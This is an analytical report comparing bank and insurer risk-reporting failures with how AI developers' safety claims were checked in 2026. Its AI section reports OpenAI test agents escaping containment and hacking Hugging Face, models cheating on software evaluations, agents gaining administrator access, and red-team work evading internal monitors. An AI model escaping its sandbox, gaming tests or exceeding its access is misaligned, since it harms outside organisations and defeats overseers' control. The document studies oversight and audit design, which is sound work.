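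This case clearly meets three of the four conditions set out at the start. Insurers report designations in a standard form, regulators accept them, and their purpose is to show credit risk. The fourth condition, that risk has grown beyond what the designations show, is disputed. The evidence so far suggests that the designations more likely than not understate the risk, but the size of the understatement is uncertain.

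The NAIC could test private ratings without waiting for a recession by having the SVO grade a random sample of privately rated bonds without seeing the agencies' grades. Random sampling would remove the selection problem that weakened the 2024 comparison. An average gap near zero would support the agencies. If the SVO's grades averaged two or three notches lower, the gap would be hard to dismiss, though the agencies could still argue that the SVO was too strict.

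A downturn would test the ratings more decisively. If private BBB bonds then defaulted about as often as public BBB bonds, and investors recovered as much, the critics would be wrong about default risk. If the private bonds performed like public BB+ or BB bonds, insurers would have held less than half the capital they needed against them. The comparison would have to cover the whole industry, because a single insurer, like a single bank, has too few defaults in a year for a reliable result. It would also have to count payment-in-kind and renegotiated loans, or private borrowers could appear safer because their lenders had agreed to wait for payment.

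## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All of the six cases except insurers' private ratings involved a collapse, a rescue, a large loss or a guilty plea. The table compares all six. The row on banks' own models covers both the Basel risk weights and JPMorgan's trading loss.

| Case | Measure | Risk it left out | How the gap arose | Who could have seen it | Intended? | What revealed it |
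|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | Leverage at quarter end | About $50 billion of borrowing | Lehman booked loans as sales | Its managers and Ernst & Young | Yes, but its legality is disputed | The bankruptcy examiner |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Capital required by a stress test | Defaults at four to five times the predicted rate | OFHEO never updated the model | OFHEO, with newer loan data | No evidence of it | The crash and rescue |
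| Banks' own models | Risk weights and value at risk | Extra defaults, extreme trading losses | Banks chose lower estimates | Risk staff and examiners | Partly; prosecutors dropped fraud charges | Loan data; trading losses and the press |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Capital ratio | A $15.1 billion fall in bond prices | The rules allowed bonds at cost | Anyone who read the accounts | Not the rule, but the bank changed its own risk model | A bond sale and a run |
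| TD Bank | Suspicious activity reports | Laundering in unscreened payments | Managers held budgets flat | Executives, internal auditors and, in part, the OCC | Managers chose the gaps; the bank pleaded guilty | Criminal investigations |
| Life insurers | Credit ratings | Possibly two or three notches of default risk | Insurers could use private ratings | Insurers, agencies and NAIC analysts | Disputed | Nothing conclusive yet |

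Most of these failures happened even though information about the risk was available. Lehman had daily reports of Repo 105, JPMorgan had a model that estimated a $6.3 billion loss, and SVB had an interest-rate measure that had breached its limit. Insurers could see the risk in the extra interest they earned. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the main exception, because OFHEO never produced the better estimate that economists later calculated.

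The entries on intent are the hardest to compare. Investigators read internal messages at Lehman, JPMorgan and TD Bank, but nobody has published similar records of why Freddie Mac chose its hedges or why insurers chose particular rating agencies. An entry of "no evidence" of intent may only mean that nobody had the power to obtain such records.

### Goodhart's claim

The British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when authorities try to use it to control something. This remark was the origin of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account evidently by Goodhart, describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He later applied it seriously, using it to examine the European Central Bank's strategy (Goodhart, 2006).

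The original observation came from the early 1970s, when central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these measures no longer moved steadily with income. The oil shock would have disturbed the relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

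Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is easier to remember but omits the statistical claim. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real, not spurious, and that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

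Goodhart's evidence came from comparing measures that authorities used for control with measures they did not. Few of the cases allow such a comparison. The German loans come closest, because researchers found the underestimates only where the estimates determined required capital. Large insurers' early move to private ratings also fits, though it shows that insurers responded to the rule, not that the ratings became less accurate.

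The law explains much less about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lending practices changed, and the old coefficients would have gone out of date even if the companies had ignored the test. Steele's point about institutions explains this without assuming any gaming. SVB's capital ratio does not fit the law either, because it had never counted losses on held-to-maturity bonds and so was not accurate to begin with. The bank's internal limit on interest-rate risk is a better example, because managers changed the model soon after the limit began to bind.

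Goodhart's account also suggests that authorities may tolerate manipulation they notice, because they want to claim success once they have set a target. The SEC and the Federal Reserve knew that Lehman counted pledged assets in its liquidity pool and left the published figure uncorrected. The available evidence does not show whether they did so for this reason or for others.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which relying heavily on a metric can fail. The cases support making such distinctions. Lehman hid a loan and OFHEO kept an old coefficient, and calling both "Goodhart's law" would suggest a common cause that the evidence does not show.

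### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding one task can harm performance on another. It gives the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

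A bank employee might face the same choice between writing reports, which the bank can count, and searching for risks that no report covers, which is work the bank can't count. Suppose each task is useless without the other, and a week's work is worth $10 × hours spent on reports × hours spent searching. On a fixed salary, the employee works 40 hours and is willing to divide them as the bank asks. When the bank adds a bonus for reports, the employee works 45 hours.

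| Pay | Hours on reports | Hours searching | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Bonus, with some searching | 37 | 8 | $2,960 |
| Bonus, with no searching | 45 | 0 | $0 |

In the middle row, the employee works longer and spends 85% more time on reports. The figures the bank can see improve, but the work is worth 26% less, even before the bank pays the bonus.

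Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the last row. They assume that an hour of reporting takes the employee as much effort as an hour of the unmeasured task, so if reports earn any bonus, the employee does best by spending every hour on them. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an employee who doesn't mind a variable income. The result also depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems realistic for most salaried staff.

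The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. Starting from 20 hours on each, one more hour on reports adds $200. If that hour comes entirely out of searching, the bank gains nothing. If it reduces searching by only half an hour, the bank gains about $100, and a modest bonus may be worth paying. If careful report-writing makes searching easier and leads to half an hour more of it, the gain is about $300 and the case for a bonus is stronger. A bank has to look at its customers to write a useful report about them, which may be why inspections of Italian banks produced more reports without simply adding poor ones.

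JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office fits the model well. Management told it to reduce risk-weighted assets, which managers could track, and the traders' response helped to triple a portfolio whose real risk was much harder to measure. TD Bank's managers could easily see whether a department had stayed within its budget, but not how much laundering it had missed. The model explains little about OFHEO or the accounting rule for SVB's bonds, because in both cases the gap could open without anyone moving effort from one task to another.

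### Checking controls instead of the activity

TD Bank left 14.6 billion transactions unscreened, too many for anyone to inspect personally, so an auditor or examiner has to look at the system that is supposed to screen them.

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability that went beyond what auditors could deliver. Auditors came to rely on organisations' internal control systems, checking the controls rather than the activity itself. Organisations then recorded their work in forms that someone could audit. This can do harm, because an organisation that documents a procedure well may look better than one that does the job well.

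This argument applies to TD Bank's program, which was adequate on paper, and to the process reforms that the Federal Reserve asked SVB to make. It also applies to part of the Lehman case, since Ernst & Young reviewed the Repo 105 policy but not the actual deals. It does not apply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where the regulator calculated a figure from the companies' mortgages but the calculation was wrong.

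The popularity of Power's ideas makes them harder to test. *There is no such thing as an audit society*, a critique, begins by acknowledging how widely his terms have spread. People now call almost any formal check an audit, and one theory is unlikely to explain all of them. Power (2019) himself argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing can add value as well as undermine it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents that paper's model of how organisations create audit trails as an answer to critics of his original thesis.

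In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain why an organisation might keep controls that do little. They argue that organisations adopt departments, programs and procedures partly because society expects them to, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But following the procedures strictly can get in the way of daily work, so staff solve practical problems informally while the official structure stays intact. Meyer and Rowan call this separation between formal procedures and daily work decoupling.

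An organisation's formal structure can stay decoupled from its actual work only if people avoid looking too closely at results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and that outside bodies often accept credentials at face value. Employees and outsiders assume that everyone else is doing their job. Meyer and Rowan call this good faith "in no way fraudulent" and say it may even help people do their best. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well.

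The Lehman case is similar because executives, auditors and lawyers relied on one another in a chain. Anti-money-laundering reporting also fits this pattern, because law enforcement agencies keep little record of whether banks' reports help them.

The theory's prediction that outsiders will avoid inspection fits these cases less well. Examiners inspected both TD Bank and SVB and criticised them repeatedly, yet the main problems remained. TD Bank's executives also went beyond innocent decoupling by giving examiners misleading assurances about new monitoring scenarios. Meyer and Rowan drew many of their examples from schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge. A bank's profit is much easier to measure than its risk, so banks may pursue profit and neglect risk for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom give.

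### Reports that made risk cheaper

A misleading report does more harm if it lowers the cost of taking risk. One can check whether it did by working out what the firm would have had to pay, or how much capital it would have needed, if the report had been accurate.

Banks' own models lowered the cost directly, because a lower risk weight lets the same capital support more loans. Large German banks lent more as their capital charges fell, which is evidence that they used the saving.

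Insurers save less per bond. If an agency rates a BB+ bond BBB, the insurer needs about $1.7 million less capital for each $100 million it holds. If its shareholders expect a 10% annual return on that capital, the saving is worth $170,000 a year, or 0.17 percentage points of yield. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable public ones, so the lower capital requirement is unlikely to be the whole attraction, though it still reduces the cost of earning the extra interest.

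The main failing of OFHEO's stress test was that it gave no warning of the risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each had billions more capital than the test required, so a slightly stricter test would not have made them raise any. They could borrow cheaply because investors expected the government to support them, not because they passed the test. Even an updated model would have shown the danger only after they had bought most of the loans that did the worst damage.

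Lehman paid more for Repo 105 than for ordinary borrowing, but the lower reported leverage helped it put off selling property and may have helped it avoid a costly downgrade. This reporting therefore made it easier for Lehman to keep the risk it already had. SVB's reporting had a similar effect. Rising interest rates caused the loss on its bonds, but carrying them at cost kept most of that loss out of its capital ratio and made it easier to delay raising new capital.

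TD Bank saved money by leaving work undone. Its misleading assurances to examiners may have delayed the penalty for this, though the available facts do not show by how long.

If a report only fails to warn, it harms people who rely on it. But a report that determines how much capital a firm must hold can increase risk even when almost nobody reads it. For example, a private letter rating can increase risk this way even though only the issuer, a few investors and the regulator have access to it.

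### The problem with studying failures

Most of these cases are known because they ended badly. Reports that worked, or that misled people without causing a disaster, rarely lead to a court-appointed examiner or a Senate inquiry. Bank supervisors' successes are especially hard to see, because their criticisms are confidential and a bank that fixes the problem may never make the news.

A set of failures can make a useful report look worthless. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and 20 of them collapse.

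| | Collapsed | Survived | Share that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 18 | 950 | 1.9% |
| Report with a warning | 2 | 30 | 6.3% |

In this invented example, 90% of the collapsed firms had clean reports, yet a firm with a warning was more than three times as likely to collapse as one without. Someone who looked only at the collapsed firms would see the first figure but couldn't calculate the second. The same problem arises with SVB, because KPMG's clean opinion on the bank is a single entry in the top row and cannot show how informative clean opinions are in general.

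Hindsight distorts the evidence because investigators know which warning turned out to matter. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached nearly three limits or warning levels a day in early 2012, and some of those thresholds may have been outdated. A manager reading the alerts at the time had to pick out the serious ones without knowing how the trades would end.

Research that did not start from a failure is the best protection against this problem. The studies of German company loans, American syndicated loans and banks' trading risk compared many banks, including ones that never collapsed. The Basel Committee's work on window dressing also covered healthy banks. These studies deserve more weight than the individual stories in judging how common understated risk is, although each covers a particular market and period.

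The six cases show that a report can satisfy its rules and the people who check it while the risk it is meant to show grows. Where internal records exist, the cases can also show how this happened. They cannot show how often such failures happen or rank their causes. They also do not show that a better report would have prevented the damage, since Valukas did not conclude this about Lehman and the size of SVB's bond loss was public.

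### When a standard test informed the market

In early 2009, investors did not know what many bank assets were worth, which banks held the worst ones, or how the government would treat a bank with too little capital. In February, the Treasury responded by announcing a test of the 19 largest American bank holding companies, according to Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's research blog. Supervisors would assess whether each company had enough capital to survive and keep lending in an unexpectedly bad recession. They then published each bank's projected losses by type of asset, along with any capital shortfall.

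In *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino tested whether the stress test gave investors new information. They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movement. The difference is the abnormal return. If a bank's shares fall 5% on a day when the market alone would explain a 1% fall, the abnormal return is −4%.

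Before the results came out, investors had largely worked out which banks would have a shortfall, but not how large the shortfalls would be. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected had more negative abnormal returns. Morgan and colleagues conclude that the test helped calm the panic by producing vital information. The share-price evidence strongly supports the claim that the test produced new information, but it gives weaker support to the claim that this helped calm the panic, because the government was also trying to reassure investors in other ways.

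Later tests are harder to judge from average returns. If good news raises one bank's shares by 3% and bad news lowers another's by 3%, the average is zero even though investors learned something about both. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner used methods that allow for this, and found that the Federal Reserve's tests produced information about the tested banks and the industry as a whole. But Heitz and Wheeler, who studied disclosures by banks with assets of $10 billion to $50 billion, note that research on other American and European tests has had mixed results.

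Disclosure also had some value in the cases that ended badly. Outsiders could use SVB's published bond values, and the bond holdings that European banks disclosed in 2011, to judge the risk for themselves, even if the official measure was wrong.

The 2009 test had the advantage of being new, so banks had little time to arrange their holdings around its scenario. Regular tests lose this advantage. By the late 2010s, after years of regular testing, some banks were buying hedges to suit the scenario they expected.

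## How AI developers' safety claims are checked in 2026, and what the checks have missed

AI companies have published safety reports on their models for only a few years, and most rules about who should check those reports are even newer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, for example by writing and running code, without a person approving each step.) By early December, California had sued OpenAI, and six technology companies had promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

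### What the companies publish

A developer usually releases a new model with a system card that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it applied. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI stated that neither of the models it covered had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested the models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound, and tested their safety at the lowest setting to reflect how most people use them.

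The thresholds come from the company's safety framework, its general policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In it, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and other companies later published their own versions.

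Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its systems is acceptable. Its August 2026 report has sections on chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend.

An AI developer writes its own safety report, sets the threshold and writes the policy on what to do when a model crosses it, whereas in banking separate bodies write the accounts, the accounting rules and the capital requirements.

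### Duties to publish, to be audited and to be safe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to report on safety. The largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require an outside audit. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified on that ground, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

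On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, which regulate the auditors. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state, according to Mondaq. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor's report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what needs fixing, and what the report's own limitations are. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in AI risk.

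Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. But a court hearing a claim that an AI model caused harm can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, which gives developers an indirect incentive to get one. On September 18 Newsom ordered state officials to move some of the deadlines up to 2027. He also asked for expert advice by November 16 on stronger measures, including auditors inside the companies, a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and wider reporting of loss-of-control events.

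Illinois goes further and will require annual audits from 2028.

The European Union comes closest to requiring AI developers to be safe. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers still decide much of what counts as acceptable risk.

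The United States has no federal equivalent. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main commitments. Each company will:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
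2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. According to the National Law Review, it carries no penalties, names no supervising agency, and does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test or whether anyone must publish the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

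| | Must publish | Must accept an audit | Must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Must follow its own framework |
| AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | No, but auditors must register | No |
| EU AI Act | In part; many documents go only to authorities | The Commission can evaluate a model | Must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| White House accord | No | Promised, not enforceable | Promised controls, not enforceable |

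Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee should aim to have held a meeting.

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards. KPMG could judge whether Silicon Valley Bank's accounts followed the rules because others had already written them. An auditor hired in December can check whether a company does what it says, but will have little basis for judging whether that is enough.

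Under the accord, auditors also check whether controls are "operating as intended", the kind of audit Power described. TD Bank's rules for Zelle payments would probably have passed, because they ran as written even though they rarely flagged anyone.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testing began before the accord. OpenAI has let independent teams evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these evaluators usually worked from outside the company, on one model at a time. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it with "employee-like access".

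In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, takes no payment for its risk assessments. Another Reuters report on CNA describes METR's terms with Anthropic. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question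 these redactions in public but may not reveal what they cover.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the third tier, which gives the most access.

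OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will also test the company's monitoring.
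- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's terms are the best to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
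|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, privileged information or model designs | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
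| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can publicly question them | For confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

The two companies have fairly similar publication terms and differ mainly in the access they give assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee.

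Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that OpenAI admits METR's work there will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. However, METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

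Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise, and judging by the published terms, he is right.

The limits on staff conversations could matter a lot. Ernst & Young learned the size of Lehman's Repo 105 transactions by interviewing an employee, Matthew Lee. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo something similar, Apollo could publish it only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, whereas Ernst & Young did not tell Lehman's audit committee what Lee had said.

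*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners normally can't, but it has no legal power to demand a document or order a change.

Apollo's review is also much smaller than the bank reviews. Its six people will work about 4,000 hours in four months, while the OCC had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan in 2012, and KPMG's people worked more than 40,000 hours on one audit of Silicon Valley Bank. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though others quoted there were more enthusiastic. KPMG's audit shows that more time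 doesn't guarantee that auditors will ask the right question, but a small team has to leave most of the company unexamined.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was smaller still. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

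### New York City's audits of hiring software

Embedded evaluation has no track record yet, but compulsory AI audits do. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants that the software is used.

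The agreed measure for the audit is the impact ratio. It is the percentage of one group that the software selects, divided by the percentage it selects from the most-selected group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found audit results at 18 employers and notices to applicants at 13, less than 5% in each case.

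The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some did not use such software, and others could decide that the law didn't cover theirs because a human had enough say in the decision. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to conclude that it never needed the audit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies may help to explain this.

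The city's enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied heavily on complaints, although applicants often can't tell that software has assessed them.

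Some of these problems are easier to avoid with frontier AI. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator can identify them without searching hundreds of websites. But California has left developers a choice much like the one New York's employers had. A company that expects a favourable audit can commission one in case it is sued, while a company with more to hide can go without. The published audits could then all be accurate and still make the industry look better than it is.

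### What reports covered before the Hugging Face attack

According to California's later complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

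OpenAI had warned about the general danger of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as the complaint notes, but the published reports were less useful for judging whether OpenAI's own test environment would stay secure.

One reason is that a system card describes a model the company is releasing. The attack happened during internal testing, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just before deployment did not adequately manage the risk. It tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. They also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

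An outside evaluation contained a hint of the attack about two weeks before it happened. On June 26, METR (2026) reported how GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had performed on software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR later investigated the attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test's scoring worked. Both cases involved AI trying to beat a test in ways its designers had not intended, though nobody could have predicted a break-in at another company from cheating on software tasks.

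At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. ITPro reports that such misconfigurations also led to incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had rated that risk very low, though not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. The later breaches do not contradict either document, because the report was about whether one model might deliberately cause a catastrophe, while the breaches involved other models and depended on whether the tests were sealed off from the real internet. The published analysis could be sound and still leave out the fact that the tests were safe only if the models could not reach outside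 systems. Silicon Valley Bank's bonds had a similar unstated condition, since they were safe only if depositors stayed.

Some evaluators tested the safeguards themselves. In March, METR reported that an employee had spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, three months after the attack, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. These exercises are probably a better guide to the risk of an escape than another test of a model's knowledge would be.

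### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its assessors. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

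CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight of its tests, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

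No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). After Bonta sued, a company spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

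Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, the most quoted number in the case. OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these were not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state might count violations differently, and it also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which would cost far more.

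Takáts showed that banks file too many reports when the law punishes them only for failing to report. AI developers may have an incentive to report too few incidents if their disclosures can be used against them in a lawsuit, because a company that looks for incidents less carefully will have fewer to disclose. A state can reduce that incentive by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

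### A policy that its author can rewrite

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the protection depends partly on how easily they can change those frameworks. Anthropic has changed its framework several times.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. The company promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, after tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had not published the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Anthropic's main list of policy versions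 did not flag the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the world may be no safer. It has replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

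That argument is plausible, and a safety policy should change as people learn more. OFHEO never updated its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with bad results. But a bank can't change accounting rules or capital requirements itself when it finds them too costly. Silicon Valley Bank could change its internal limit on interest-rate risk, or the model behind it, and did so when the limit became inconvenient.

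A compliance audit would miss this kind of change. Suppose Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards while a competitor was close behind. In January 2026 that would have broken its policy. In March it could have been consistent with the policy, although the danger was the same. An auditor working under AB 1405 has to report whether the company followed its internal standards, so the same conduct could lead to a bad report in January and a good one in March. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a significant change to its framework within 30 days and give reasons. The public can then object, but the law does not let the state refuse the change.

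### Why AI risk is harder to check than a bank's

A bank's accounts are in money, so an analyst could compare the loss on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds with its equity. Nobody can make a similar comparison from a system card, because OpenAI's "High" threshold and Anthropic's ASL-3 are categories that each company defines for itself, and no formula adds the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of a biological weapon or compares the total with the strength of the safeguards.

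A model's test score can depend on a disputed choice about how to count cheating. Suppose a model completes six of ten tasks but cheats on two of those six. Its score is 60% if the evaluator accepts the cheating, 40% if they count the two tasks as failures, and 50% if they leave them out. Financial auditors also disagree about valuations, but accounting standards narrow the choices.

Developers sometimes have to rely on even weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supported its case on automated AI research partly with a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) found in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research, which had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The check worked in that METR had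 access to the argument and said publicly that it was inadequate. But METR could not calculate a corrected figure, whereas a bank examiner might be able to correct the price of a mispriced bond.

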